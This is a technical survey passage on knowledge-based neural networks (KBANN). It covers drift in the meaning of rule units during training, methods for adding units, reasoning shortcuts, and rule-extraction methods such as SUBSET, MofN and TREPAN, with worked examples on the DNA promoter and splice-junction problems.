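When they extract rules, Towell and Shavlik assume that training "does not significantly alter the meaning of units", so that a unit still detects what its name refers to. They base this on examining trained networks, where they found the meanings "usually are quite stable". Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also rely on observation. Neither paper gives a measure of stability, such as how often a unit agrees with its original clauses before and after training. The promoter rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted offer some indirect support, because the ones labelled *minus-10* still mostly give positive weight to the nucleotides of TATAAT.

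Towell and Shavlik also cite a reason for doubt from Sutton (1986). *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* argues that backpropagation tends to change the units that are already useful and leave idle ones alone. In one example, an output unit receives links with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 from three hidden units. A change inside the third unit affects the output ten times as much as the same change inside the second, and a hundred times as much as one inside the first. Backpropagation makes its largest changes where they have the most effect. If new examples call for a new feature, it therefore changes the third unit most, even though that unit has already learned something useful. It would be better to build the new feature from an idle unit. If a feature stopped being useful, weakening its outgoing link would preserve it for later,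 but backpropagation changes the feature as well.

Sutton's argument applies to KBANN, though not to every clause. The correction to a hidden unit depends on its outgoing weight times its slope. For a clause unit that misses one condition, this is 4 × 0.105, or 0.42. For an extra hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0.1 and an activation of 0.5, it is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, so the clause unit's correction is about 17 times as large. But a clause that misses three conditions has a slope of only about 0.00005, which makes the extra unit's correction more than 100 times as large as the clause unit's. Clauses that nearly apply are therefore probably the most exposed to drift.

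A more serious problem arises when the theory lacks a concept that the task requires. Towell and Shavlik admit that the network then modifies existing terms to make up for the missing ones, which "often leads to large shifts in the meaning of terms". In a later paper, they add that KBANN can handle a missing rule only by altering an existing one to represent both, which makes the network very hard to interpret and may force correct rules to change. Opitz and Shavlik, in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also warn that training can corrupt rules, "even those that were initially correct".

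More training data does not make up for a missing unit. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik took a small artificial rule base in which two clauses supported one of the conclusions. They added a third clause for that conclusion to the target that the network had to learn. Even when trained on every possible example, the KBANN network could not completely learn the target, because it had no unit for the third clause.

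Towell and Shavlik claim that meanings are usually stable and that they often shift when terms are missing. Both claims can be true, but the user rarely knows which case applies. People revise a rule base because they suspect it is incomplete, and they can't list the missing concepts in advance. For the splice-junction theory, Towell and colleagues knew only from earlier experiments that some necessary terms were absent.

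### Keeping the units close to the rules

One countermeasure is to penalize the network for moving away from its initial weights. Towell and Shavlik experimented with adding this term to the error that training minimizes:

λ × Σ (ωᵢ − ωᵢ,init)² / [1 + (ωᵢ − ωᵢ,init)²]

Here ωᵢ is a weight, ωᵢ,init is its value before training, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to mistakes on the examples. A small change in a weight adds roughly λ times the square of that change to the penalty, and no single weight can add more than λ. The penalty was meant to make trained networks easier to interpret. None of the experiments in the 1994 paper used it, so their results do not show how well it works.

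The formula suggests that the penalty would work only partly, because it measures how far the numbers move, not whether the rule's logic changes. In the example above, changing the weights from 4, 4 and 4 to 4.5, 4.2 and 3.1 adds a penalty of about 0.69λ. The bias matters most in that example, but the formula as written is a sum over weights. If it also covers the bias, the drop from 10 to 7 adds another 0.9λ, for a total of about 1.6λ. Doubling all three weights and the bias would leave the unit requiring exactly the same three conditions, but the penalty would be about 3.8λ, more than twice that for the change that rewrites the clause.

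The penalty also does little to discourage weak links. Moving 30 links from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.3λ to it, while moving one link from 0 to 3 adds 0.9λ. Both changes can add 3 to the unit's net input, but the one with the smaller penalty would be harder for a reader to see.

In their rule-extraction experiments, Towell and Shavlik used weight decay instead, multiplying every weight by 0.99999 after each example. This discourages weak links, but it pulls weights toward zero rather than toward the experts' values. Training could last up to 500 passes through about 95 promoter sequences. Over that many steps, decay alone would reduce a rule's weight from 4 to about 2.5.

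Freezing gives a firmer guarantee. Training cannot change what a frozen definitional unit detects if the unit takes its input directly from the facts, as the units for groups of nucleotides do in the splice-junction network. A frozen unit further up is less secure because training may change the units that feed into it. Freezing also prevents training from correcting a rule, so it suits only rules that the expert is sure about.

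### Adding units for missing concepts

If missing terms cause much of the drift, giving the network spare units should make the named ones drift less. Towell and colleagues added five spare units to the splice-junction network. Each covered 20 neighboring nucleotides and linked to only one output, to make it easier to interpret. The extra units made both the network and the rules extracted from it more accurate. The new rules had only three to six conditions each, and 14 of the 20 conditions in a typical set recurred in at least six of nine other training runs.

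But extra units do not necessarily learn only new concepts. One of them learned to detect C, A and G in the last three positions before a donor site. The experts' donor rule already specifies A or C, then A, then G in those positions, so the new unit partly duplicates it. Towell and colleagues describe the new rules as additional evidence for the original ones. Until a biologist works out what an extra unit detects, its only label is the region it covers.

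TopGen, which Opitz and Shavlik developed, decides where to add units by looking at the network's errors. It first trains an ordinary KBANN network. It then uses the training examples to count, for each unit, how often the unit is wrongly inactive and how often it is wrongly active, and adds new units where the counts point to a problem:

- If an OR unit is too often inactive, TopGen gives it a new unit as another alternative, which is like writing a new clause. If the unit is an AND, TopGen places an OR above it that accepts either the old unit or a new one.
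- If an AND unit is too often active, TopGen gives it a new unit as a further condition. If the unit is an OR, TopGen places an AND above it that requires both the old unit and a new one.

TopGen trains each expanded network, puts it in a queue with the others, takes the best one and repeats the process. Expanding networks this way is closer to editing rules than anything in KBANN, because each addition to a network corresponds to a new clause or condition.

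Opitz and Shavlik tested TopGen on three DNA problems, including a larger promoter problem with 936 examples and 31 rules, and let it consider 500 networks for each. They report how much a later system, REGENT, reduced the errors of both KBANN and TopGen, and TopGen's improvement over KBANN follows from those figures.

| Problem | Hidden units, KBANN | Hidden units, TopGen (average) | TopGen's reduction in KBANN's error |
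|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome-binding sites | 18 | 42 | about 2% |
| Splice junctions | 21 | 28 | about 6% |
| Promoters | 31 | 40 | about 15% |

For promoters, adding nine units removed about a seventh of the errors, which may well be worth having more units to read. For ribosome-binding sites, adding 24 unnamed units more than doubled the number of hidden units but removed hardly any errors. REGENT, which also recombines parts of different networks, was more accurate but larger still, with an average of 75 hidden units for promoters. Opitz and Shavlik found that large parts of such networks did nothing or duplicated other parts. All these comparisons measure error and leave open whether the original units kept their meanings better once the new ones were available, which matters more for transparency.

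### Where the inserted knowledge is

KBANN's training never adds or removes a unit or a link, so the network has the same structure before and after training. If the experts' knowledge were mainly in that structure, most of it would survive training. Towell and Shavlik tested whether it is, though their aim was to explain KBANN's accuracy.

They built a KBANN network and a copy with the same units and links, but with every weight that came from the rules, and every bias, replaced by a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained and tested both versions on the promoter data by tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the examples, tests on the rest and rotates until each tenth has served as the test set. They repeated this for eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, for a total of 110 repetitions and 1,100 trained networks of each kind.

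The structure-only networks made more errors on new promoter sequences than the standard KBANN networks and took longer to train, and both differences were significant at the 99.5 percent level. Their error rate was also slightly higher than that of ordinary networks with a single layer of hidden units and no rules, but this difference was not significant.

In a companion experiment, Towell and Shavlik tested whether the rules help only by identifying the relevant nucleotides. They linked the hidden units of ordinary networks only to nucleotides that appear in the rules, which left about a quarter of the usual links. They then restored the missing links in steps of 5 percent. The networks did best with 15 percent restored, when they outperformed ordinary networks but were still significantly worse than KBANN. Towell and Shavlik conclude that KBANN's advantage probably comes from the structure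 and the initial weights together.

The way KBANN adds links makes the poor result for structure alone less surprising. In the promoter network, all twelve clause units are linked to all 228 inputs, so only the weights distinguish a minus-10 clause from a minus-35 clause. Some of the deficit may also be because the promoter network has several layers, and such networks were hard to train from random weights. Training preserves the wiring, which was of little use by itself, but changes the weights and biases, which contain the experts' specific claims.

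This doesn't mean that training erases those claims, because the experiment removed the knowledge before training and did not measure how much inserted knowledge remains afterwards. Towell and Shavlik raised the opposite concern, that the inserted theory keeps the network from moving far enough away from it. They considered this a possible reason why KBANN did slightly worse than ordinary networks on splice junctions when there were many examples.

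### Right answers from wrong concepts

A closely related problem occurs in neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. In many of these systems, a network converts raw input such as an image into concepts, and fixed rules derive an answer from them. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where the system "reaches the right predictions through the wrong concepts".

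*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example with the digits 0 to 3, in which the labels of two images must sum to 3. Suppose the network labels every digit d as 3 − d, reading 0 as 3 and 1 as 2. If the true digits a and b sum to 3, its labels sum to (3 − a) + (3 − b) = 6 − 3 = 3, so it always satisfies the rule even though every label is wrong. The mistake shows up only when someone uses the labels for another task. Asked to add two images of the digit 1, the system would answer 4 because it reads each 1 as a 2.

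*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states the general condition as β(α(c)) = β(c), where c is an assignment of concepts, β gives the answer that follows from c, and α is a relabelling. Whenever this holds, the answers contain no evidence against the relabelled concepts.

KBANN's promoter network allows such a relabelling. *Contact* requires both *minus-35* and *minus-10*, and the two units have links from the same units below and to the same unit above. If they exchanged all their weights and biases, the network would give the same answer for every sequence, but *minus-35* would detect TATAAT. A complete exchange is unlikely because training starts from the experts' meanings and moves in small steps. A partial exchange is easier because a minus-10 clause has links to the nucleotides around position −35 and can come to depend on them, and the training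 labels record only whether the whole sequence is a promoter. In the structure-only networks, only a unit's name connected it to a region of DNA from the start.

The analogy is imperfect. KBANN's inputs are facts whose meaning is already settled, so only the intermediate conclusions can lose their intended meaning. But KBANN trains the rules as well as the concepts, which gives it more ways to reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

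*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), drawing partly on a 2025 result by Andolfi and Giunchiglia, explains that gradient-based training has no way to escape a shortcut, because every shortcut corresponds to an optimum of the training objective. According to *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), systems with shortcuts can still reach near-perfect accuracy when they learn from final answers alone. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network can also satisfy a rule trivially, as when it never breaks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" because it never reports a pedestrian.

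Most of the proposed remedies add information about the concepts themselves. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses one labelled image per digit, which is enough to rule out the reversed reading in the example above. *Soft Ontology Priors* uses background knowledge about how the concepts are related. Another approach leaves the ambiguity unresolved and has the system assign equal confidence to every reading that fits the data, for example by training several networks to differ from one another. KBANN's initial weights serve a similar purpose to the labelled images, since they specify what each unit should detect, but they apply only at the start of training.

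The danger is greatest when someone reuses a concept. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) considers a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights but correctly stops for both. The confusion becomes dangerous in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but may not ignore someone crossing the road. A biologist runs the same kind of risk by using the revised *minus-10* rule from a promoter network to search for binding sites. High accuracy on promoters would not show that the rule identifies binding sites correctly, and the promoter dataset has no binding-site labels to check it against.

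## From weights back to rules

A trained KBANN network stores the revised knowledge as a few thousand numbers, and the last step is to turn these back into rules. The methods designed for KBANN do this one unit at a time.

### Reading a unit as a rule

These methods assume that every unit is either on, with an activation near 1, or off, with an activation near 0. Each link then carries either its full weight or nothing, and a unit is on exactly when the weights of its links from units that are on add up to more than its bias. A rule with true-or-false conditions can express this, but it could not express a unit whose output depended on whether *minus-35* had an activation of 0.8 or 0.95.

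Towell and Shavlik consider the assumption mild, because a steeper logistic function pushes every activation toward 0 or 1, and they report that it held in the networks they examined. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, is more doubtful that it holds for networks in general, because hidden units often use intermediate activations. KBANN's networks are probably a favorable case, since their units start with large weights taken from rules.

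Assuming that units are either on or off can hide errors even in a KBANN network. In the earlier example of an AND unit with five true intermediate conclusions, the unit stays inactive because its inputs fall slightly short of 1. An extraction program that makes this assumption counts each condition at its full weight of 4 and gets 20, which exceeds the bias of 18. It therefore returns the experts' original rule, even though the network does not follow it. A program can thus describe each unit correctly on its own and still be wrong about how the units behave together.

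### SUBSET: finding every sufficient combination

The direct way to extract rules is to look for sets of conditions that guarantee an active unit, whatever the other conditions are. Craven gives a small example, a unit with a bias of 9 and five links, here called A to E, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. If A and B are true and E is false, the net input is at least 10. C and D cannot lower it, so "A and B and not E" is a valid rule. Without "not E" the net input could fall to 6, so the condition has to stay. The full search finds three rules:

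- A and B and C
- A and B and not E
- A and C and not E

Towell and Shavlik call this approach SUBSET. Saito and Nakano, and separately Fu, had developed similar methods earlier. If every unit is either fully on or fully off and the search is complete, the rules reproduce the network exactly, and only the expert's original wording is lost.

There can be too many sets of conditions to check. The sign of a weight shows whether its condition can appear plainly or only with "not", so each condition is either in the rule or out of it, and a unit with n links has 2ⁿ candidate rules. Craven's unit has five links and therefore 32 candidates. A clause unit in the promoter network has 228 inputs and therefore about 4 × 10⁶⁸ candidates, though many are impossible because a position holds only one nucleotide. Trying the heaviest links first saves work, because if the heaviest link is not enough alone,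 no other single link is. But Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that the search still grows exponentially.

Even a perfect search could return too many rules to store. The minus-10 unit from the earlier example has trained weights of 4.5, 4.2 and 3.1 and a bias of 7. If one nucleotide at each of the other 54 positions also had a link with a weight of 0.1, the T at position −12, which contributes 4.5, would activate the unit together with any 26 of those nucleotides. There are about 1.9 quadrillion ways to choose 26 from 54, and each gives a separate clause that no shorter clause covers.

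Practical versions therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed no more than four conditions per rule and still extracted over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. A length limit works poorly for the promoter theory because one of its clauses for *conformation* has 17 conditions. With a limit below 17, the program would miss that clause even if training had not changed it.

Towell and Shavlik limit the number of rules instead. Their version of SUBSET first collects up to a fixed number of sets of positive links that exceed the bias. For each set, it then looks for negative links that could cancel the surplus. In Craven's unit, A and B exceed the bias by 1, and E can cancel that. The program creates a new term, *z*, and writes the rules "z if E" and "conclusion if A and B and not z". When set to produce a manageable number of rules, SUBSET found about 300 for each of the two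 DNA problems. The limits leave out any combinations the search has not reached, and the new terms mean nothing to an expert.

A long list of rules can also hide a simple pattern. Craven's three rules together require A and any two of B, C and "not E". Towell and Shavlik often saw such patterns in SUBSET's output and designed their next method to look for them directly.

### MofN: treating similar links as interchangeable

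MofN assumes that the links into a unit fall into a few groups, and that the conditions within a group are equally important. If so, a rule needs to specify only how many conditions in each group must hold. Towell and Shavlik illustrate the method in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with a unit Z that has seven links and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and those from B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

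In the clustering step, the program starts with each link in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. Unit Z ends up with its three heavy links in one group and its four light links in the other.

The grouping depends only on the weights, which no longer show which conditions were the experts' own, so a condition from an expert's clause and a link that KBANN added can end up in the same group. For example, one extracted promoter rule for *minus-35* has a group of five nucleotides, TTGAT, with a common weight of 4.0. The experts' clauses require a C, not a T, in the last of these positions. The T came from an added link, but it has the same weight in the rule as the four nucleotides that the experts named, while the C has a weight of only 1.5.

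**Averaging.** Every link in a group gets the group's average weight, which for Z is 6.1 or 1.1. This removes small differences in importance, which sometimes decide the answer. Suppose three conditions have weights of 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2 and the bias is 8.55. The second and third conditions together reach only 8.5, so they do not activate the unit, but the other two pairs do. With the average weight of 4.3, every pair reaches 8.6 and activates the unit.

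Averaging has a larger effect on weak links. Links of 0.1 and −0.1 are close enough to merge, and a group with equal numbers of both averages zero. But in the trained network, a sequence containing 30 of the nucleotides with positive links and none of those with negative links would have received an extra 3 from them.

The program next **eliminates** groups of links that do not affect the unit. For Z, it can identify them by arithmetic. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, below the bias of 10.9, while two heavy links alone add up to 12.2, above it. The light links never change the outcome, so the program can remove them.

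When arithmetic alone cannot show whether a group is needed, MofN uses the training examples. It sets the group's contribution to zero and checks whether the unit switches between on and off for any example. If the unit never switches, MofN removes the group. This can remove a condition that matters only in rare cases, because none of those cases is among the 106 promoter examples. An expert may have written the condition because the case is rare and important.

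The program could also remove groups that are needed if it tests them one at a time, as the published description suggests. Suppose a unit has a bias of 7 and two groups each contribute 8 whenever it should be active. Removing either group alone changes nothing, so neither counts as necessary, and the program could remove both.

**Re-optimizing the biases.** The changes so far can raise the error rate considerably, so MofN freezes the remaining weights and retrains the biases. It uses a logistic function at least five times as steep, which makes the units behave more like switches. Retraining makes no real difference in Z. In general, though, the threshold of a rule, and so the number M in an M-of-N rule, comes from this second round of training and not from the network the user wanted to understand.

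Whether that is a fault depends on what the rules are for. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, separates two aims that researchers had mixed up. One is to obtain accurate, readable rules, with the network as a tool for finding them. The other is to understand a particular network. They conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because a rule that is faithful to the network must repeat the mistake. Theory revision is mostly done for the first aim, and retraining the biases to reduce errors serves it well. But someone who has to approve the network for use needs rules that show its mistakes.

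**Extracting.** The program can now write down the unit as it stands:

Z if 6.1 × (number true of A, C, F) > 10.9

This numerical rule is an exact description of the altered unit, provided that the unit acts as a switch.

In the final step, simplifying, the program tries to remove the weights. One true condition gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F". Any bias from 10.5 to just under 12.2 would have led to the same rule, so the exact bias is lost too. If the bias were 10, one heavy link and all four light ones would also be enough, and the program would have to keep the light group.

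The method saves a lot of time. Clustering takes time proportional to the square of the number of links into a unit, and elimination takes time proportional to the number of links times the number of examples. Towell and Shavlik could not give an exact total because the biases need further training, but they estimate that the whole method takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of links, which is about 12 million for 228 links.

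MofN needs weights that are already fairly well clustered, which is reasonable to expect when they all started at 4, −4 or near zero. The weights of an ordinary network start at random values and tend to be much less clustered. Craven and Shavlik later added a term to the training error that draws weights into clusters, so that the method could work on ordinary networks too.

### From one numerical rule to nineteen clauses

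Many units keep more than one group of links, and then simplification is less tidy. Towell and Shavlik give this example:

A if 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

Two conditions from the first group give 10.2, which is enough. One gives only 5.1, so two from the second group are also required, bringing the total to 12.1. All three conditions from the second group give 10.5, which is enough without any from the first. MofN therefore replaces the numerical rule with three M-of-N rules, each of which expands into ordinary clauses.

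| M-of-N rule for A | Ordinary clauses | Conditions in each clause |
|---|---|---|
| at least 2 of B, C, D, E | 6 | 2 |
| at least 1 of B, C, D, E and at least 2 of X, Y, Z | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 |
| X and Y and Z | 1 | 3 |

The single rule with seven conditions becomes 19 clauses with 51 conditions in total. None of the 19 is redundant, so expressing the same rule more briefly in the experts' original notation would require new intermediate terms.

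The number of clauses is also sensitive to the weights. If the weight of 5.1 were 4.9, two conditions from the first group would give only 9.8 and would need a contribution from the second, so the rule would expand into 35 clauses instead of 19. A change of 0.2 in that weight would look like a major revision to someone comparing the two lists.

In general, an M-of-N rule stands for "N choose M" clauses, the number of ways to pick M conditions from N:

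N! / [M! (N − M)!]

An M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N conditions to hold, expands into one clause of M conditions for each way of choosing M from N. A 2-of-3 rule becomes three clauses. The splice-junction rule that at least six of ten positions contain C or T becomes 210 clauses with 1,260 conditions, and a 10-of-20 rule becomes 184,756 clauses. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) measures a rule's complexity by the total number of conditions, M × (N choose M), and its extraction method weighs this number against the rule's errors. With no weight on complexity, the method picks the most faithful rule, and with enough weight, it picks a rule with a single condition or one that always gives the same answer.

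That measure overstates how hard M-of-N rules are to understand, since most people find "at least six of these ten" easier to grasp than 210 clauses. But the expansion does show that an expert who approves a 6-of-10 rule is approving all 210 combinations, probably without having looked at each one.

If removing the weights would take more than five rules, MofN leaves the numerical rule as it is. Most of the published promoter rules for the two binding sites stayed in this form. The *minus-35* rule with the group TTGAT reads, in full:

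minus-35 if 4.0 × (matches with TTGAT) + 1.5 × (matches with TCC) − 1.5 × (matches with RGAGG) > 10

All three patterns lie within the same five positions, −36 to −32, with TCC at the last three. R means A or G. Five positions allow 1,024 different sequences, and the experts' clause for these positions accepts only TTGAC. Checking every sequence shows that the extracted rule accepts 105, including TTGAC. The rule is short because it leaves the arithmetic to the reader, so an expert could not easily guess that number from the formula.

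### Different rules that give the same answers

We could not recover the clauses the experts wrote from the network's answers alone, even if training had changed nothing, because many different rule bases give the same answers in every case.

Redundant clauses can be lost in extraction. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, prove that if the rules contain no negation, exactly one rule base without redundant clauses or repeated conditions produces a given set of immediate conclusions. It is also the smallest. This gives extraction a definite result, but experts do not always write the smallest rule base. The redundant clauses in the promoter theory may reflect slightly different patterns reported in separate publications, and no method that uses only the network's answers can recover them.

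When rules can include negation, more than one smallest rule base may express the same function. Lehmann and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to this one. A conclusion follows if A and C are both true or both false, which takes two clauses to express. It also follows when A is false and B and C are true, and a third clause can cover that case as either "not A and B" or "B and C". Both versions have three clauses of two conditions each, nothing shorter works, and they agree on every combination of facts. But an expert would read the third clause as a claim about what happens when A is false in the first version, and about what B and C do together in the second.

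The choice between such versions can be arbitrary. Lehmann and colleagues also describe a program that builds a rule base one clause at a time, always choosing the clause that covers the most remaining cases. For a function of four facts, one run produced six clauses with 17 conditions, while another that broke ties differently produced five clauses with 14. The number of candidate clauses grows quickly with the number of facts. Random functions of ten facts had an average of 584 valid clauses that could not be shortened, any of which could be part of the rule base.

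The largest loss is the intermediate conclusions. Without its redundant clauses, the promoter theory has two clauses for *minus-35*, three for *minus-10* and four for *conformation*. These combine in 24 ways, but four are impossible because they require two different nucleotides at the same position. The original 14 clauses therefore give the same answer for every sequence as a flat list of 20 clauses that mention only nucleotides and leave out the binding sites and contact. Someone who saw only the network's answers would have no reason to prefer the original theory to the flat list, or the reverse.

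SUBSET and MofN extract a separate rule for each unit in the network, which keeps the hierarchy of names. This hierarchy is the main thing that unit-by-unit extraction preserves, and preserving it depends on each unit still representing the concept it is labeled with.

### How hard is the problem in general?

Several results show that no fast method is likely to extract rules from every network. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for every problem in the large class called NP. Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard and so is learning rules directly from data, which means that skipping the network does not avoid the difficulty.

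Much of the difficulty comes from asking for the shortest rules. *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity* (2011) considers sets of rules that vote on the answer, and proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set that fits given examples, even when ordinary clauses without negation produced those examples. The paper cites a similar result from 1987 for ordinary clauses. Explaining a single decision is also hard. According to *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021), it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees one answer of a multilayer network with true-or-false inputs.

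Checking whether a proposed rule holds for every input of a network is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that this problem is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample disproves a rule and is quick to verify, but no known method can quickly establish in every case that none exists. The result covers ordinary and M-of-N rules, for networks of simple switches and for networks of ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

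The proof starts from a logic puzzle, a list of clauses that each require at least one of three statements to be true. Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if its inputs satisfy every clause. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly, which is a standard hard problem.

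These are worst cases, and a network trained on promoters need not be one of them. They also do not apply in the same way to a single on-or-off unit, where a program can check a clause by adding up the weights under the least favorable values of the other conditions. SUBSET is slow because a unit may need so many clauses, even though each one is easy to check. MofN is fast because it groups the links and never checks whether the finished rules, taken together, agree with the original network on every input, so users have to measure that agreement on examples.

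Network size remains an obstacle in practice. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, found that most of the methods it covered were for networks with at most three hidden layers.

### Thrun's interval analysis

Sebastian Thrun's method, published in 1995, checks rules against the whole network without assuming that hidden units are either on or off, or that they have a meaning. Craven describes it as a stronger version of an earlier method by Gallant. Both work with ranges of activation. To test "promoter if A and B", Gallant's method sets A and B to 1 and lets every other input vary from 0 to 1. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible activation of each unit, layer by layer. If even the lowest possible output counts as "promoter", the rule must hold.

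This calculation is weak because it treats hidden units as independent. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, one with a net input 8x − 4 above its bias and the other with 4 − 8x. When one activation rises, the other falls by the same amount, so they always add up to 1. If the output unit has a weight of 8 from each and a bias of 6, its net input is always 8 and it is always active. But each hidden activation can by itself be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.982, and if both could be 0.018 together, the output's net input would be only 0.29. Gallant's method cannot exclude that combination, so it cannot confirm the true rule that the output is always active.

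Thrun's method also works backwards. Suppose the output is inactive. The two hidden activations must then add up to no more than 0.75. Since each is at least 0.018, neither can be above 0.732, which restricts x to between 0.374 and 0.626. With x in that range, each hidden activation is at least 0.268, so neither can exceed 0.482. The limit on one unit now requires x to be below 0.491, and the limit on the other requires x to be above 0.509. No value meets both requirements, so the output can never be inactive, which proves the rule.

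Thrun uses linear programming for each of these steps to find the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. The same technique can test M-of-N rules, because "at least M of these N inputs" is a linear constraint. A rule that passes is certain to hold for the network, which neither MofN nor the limited version of SUBSET can guarantee.

The method can still fail to confirm a true rule because it ignores some dependencies between hidden units. It then tends to accept only narrower rules with extra conditions. It also needs candidate rules to test, which Thrun searched for either by trying the shortest rules first or by starting from a training example and gradually widening the range of values the rule allows. Craven judged it perhaps the most general method available at the time, but said it scales poorly because it lacks an efficient search.

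The resulting rules relate inputs directly to outputs and leave out *minus-35* and *contact*. One could treat a named hidden unit as an output and test rules about it in the same way. This would give each name a checked description, but the method cannot test whether the name is right for the unit.

### TREPAN: learning from the network's answers

TREPAN builds a decision tree from a network's answers, without examining the inside of the network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as a new learning problem in which the network supplies the training answers. The program presents cases to the network, records its answers and builds a tree that imitates them. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case, and each path through the questions ends in an answer.

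An ordinary decision-tree program runs short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the examples among more branches. To make up for this, TREPAN can create new cases and have the network classify them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a question. To create a case, it picks a value for each fact at random, in proportion to how often that value occurs in the training data. The case must also fit the answers on the path to that point in the tree.

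TREPAN extends the tree where it expects the greatest gain in fidelity. It gives each open branch a score:

(share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

If 40 percent of cases reach a branch and its fidelity is 90 percent, the branch scores 0.04. A branch that only 10 percent of cases reach, but whose fidelity is 50 percent, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. TREPAN stops extending a branch when, with 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of its cases have the same answer. The user can also limit the size of the whole tree, and in these experiments the limit was 15 questions.

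Each question can be an M-of-N test. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It does not use the same fact in two either-or tests on one path, because otherwise making up a case that satisfies all the earlier answers could become a hard logic problem like the ones in Wurm's proof.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems, using ordinary networks with at most one layer of hidden units and no expert rules. One was a larger version of the promoter problem, with 468 examples. C4.5 is a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the training data.

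| Problem | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, TREPAN | Accuracy, C4.5 | Fidelity, TREPAN | Questions in tree, TREPAN | Questions in tree, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

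On every problem, the tree that imitated the network was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. The imitating tree also had fewer questions, although M-of-N questions take longer to read. Much of what the network had learned therefore fits into about ten questions.

Fidelity was lowest on promoters, where the tree and the network disagreed on one sequence in seven. The tree matched the correct answers slightly more often than it matched the network. Because there are only two possible answers, the figures imply that the promoter tree repeated only about 40 percent of the network's mistakes and made many of its own, whereas the voting tree repeated about 83 percent. A biologist who used the promoter tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them.

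Because TREPAN uses only the network's outputs, it works with any number of layers, any kind of unit and any training method, and even with programs that are not neural networks. This generality has a drawback for theory revision. The tests in the tree refer only to the original facts, so a tree extracted from a KBANN promoter network would test nucleotides and leave out *minus-35*, *minus-10* and *contact*. It would have no clause boundaries to compare with the old ones, and nobody could trace a test back to the rule it replaced. The experts would get a readable account of how to recognize promoters, but they would have to work out for themselves how their theory had changed.

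## How much the extracted rules recover

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN and SUBSET on trained KBANN networks for both DNA problems. They used all 106 promoter sequences but, because of processing constraints, only 1,000 randomly chosen sequences from the 3,190 in the splice-junction set. For each problem they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, which produced 100 trained networks, and extracted rules with both methods. They then measured the rules' accuracy on sequences held out of training, and how often the rules agreed with their network on the training sequences.

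### Agreement with the network

The second measure is fidelity. Towell and Shavlik also split it according to whether the network's own answer was right.

| Problem and method | Fidelity overall | Fidelity when the network was right | Fidelity when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
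| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

MofN does better than SUBSET overall on both problems, but at least one figure in its promoter row must be wrong. Overall fidelity is an average of the two figures to its right, weighted by how often the network was right and wrong, so it must lie between them. The row gives 99 as the average of 98 and 10, which is too high even allowing for rounding.

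The SUBSET row for promoters helps locate the mistake, because it describes the same networks. Its three figures are consistent only if the networks misclassified roughly 3 to 6 percent of their training sequences. At that error rate, the printed 98 and 10 percent would give MofN an overall fidelity of about 93 to 95 percent. For 99 percent and 10 percent both to be right, the networks would have to misclassify fewer than 2 percent of the sequences, which contradicts the SUBSET row. The 99 percent is therefore probably the wrong figure, and it is also the one most likely to appear in a summary of the method.

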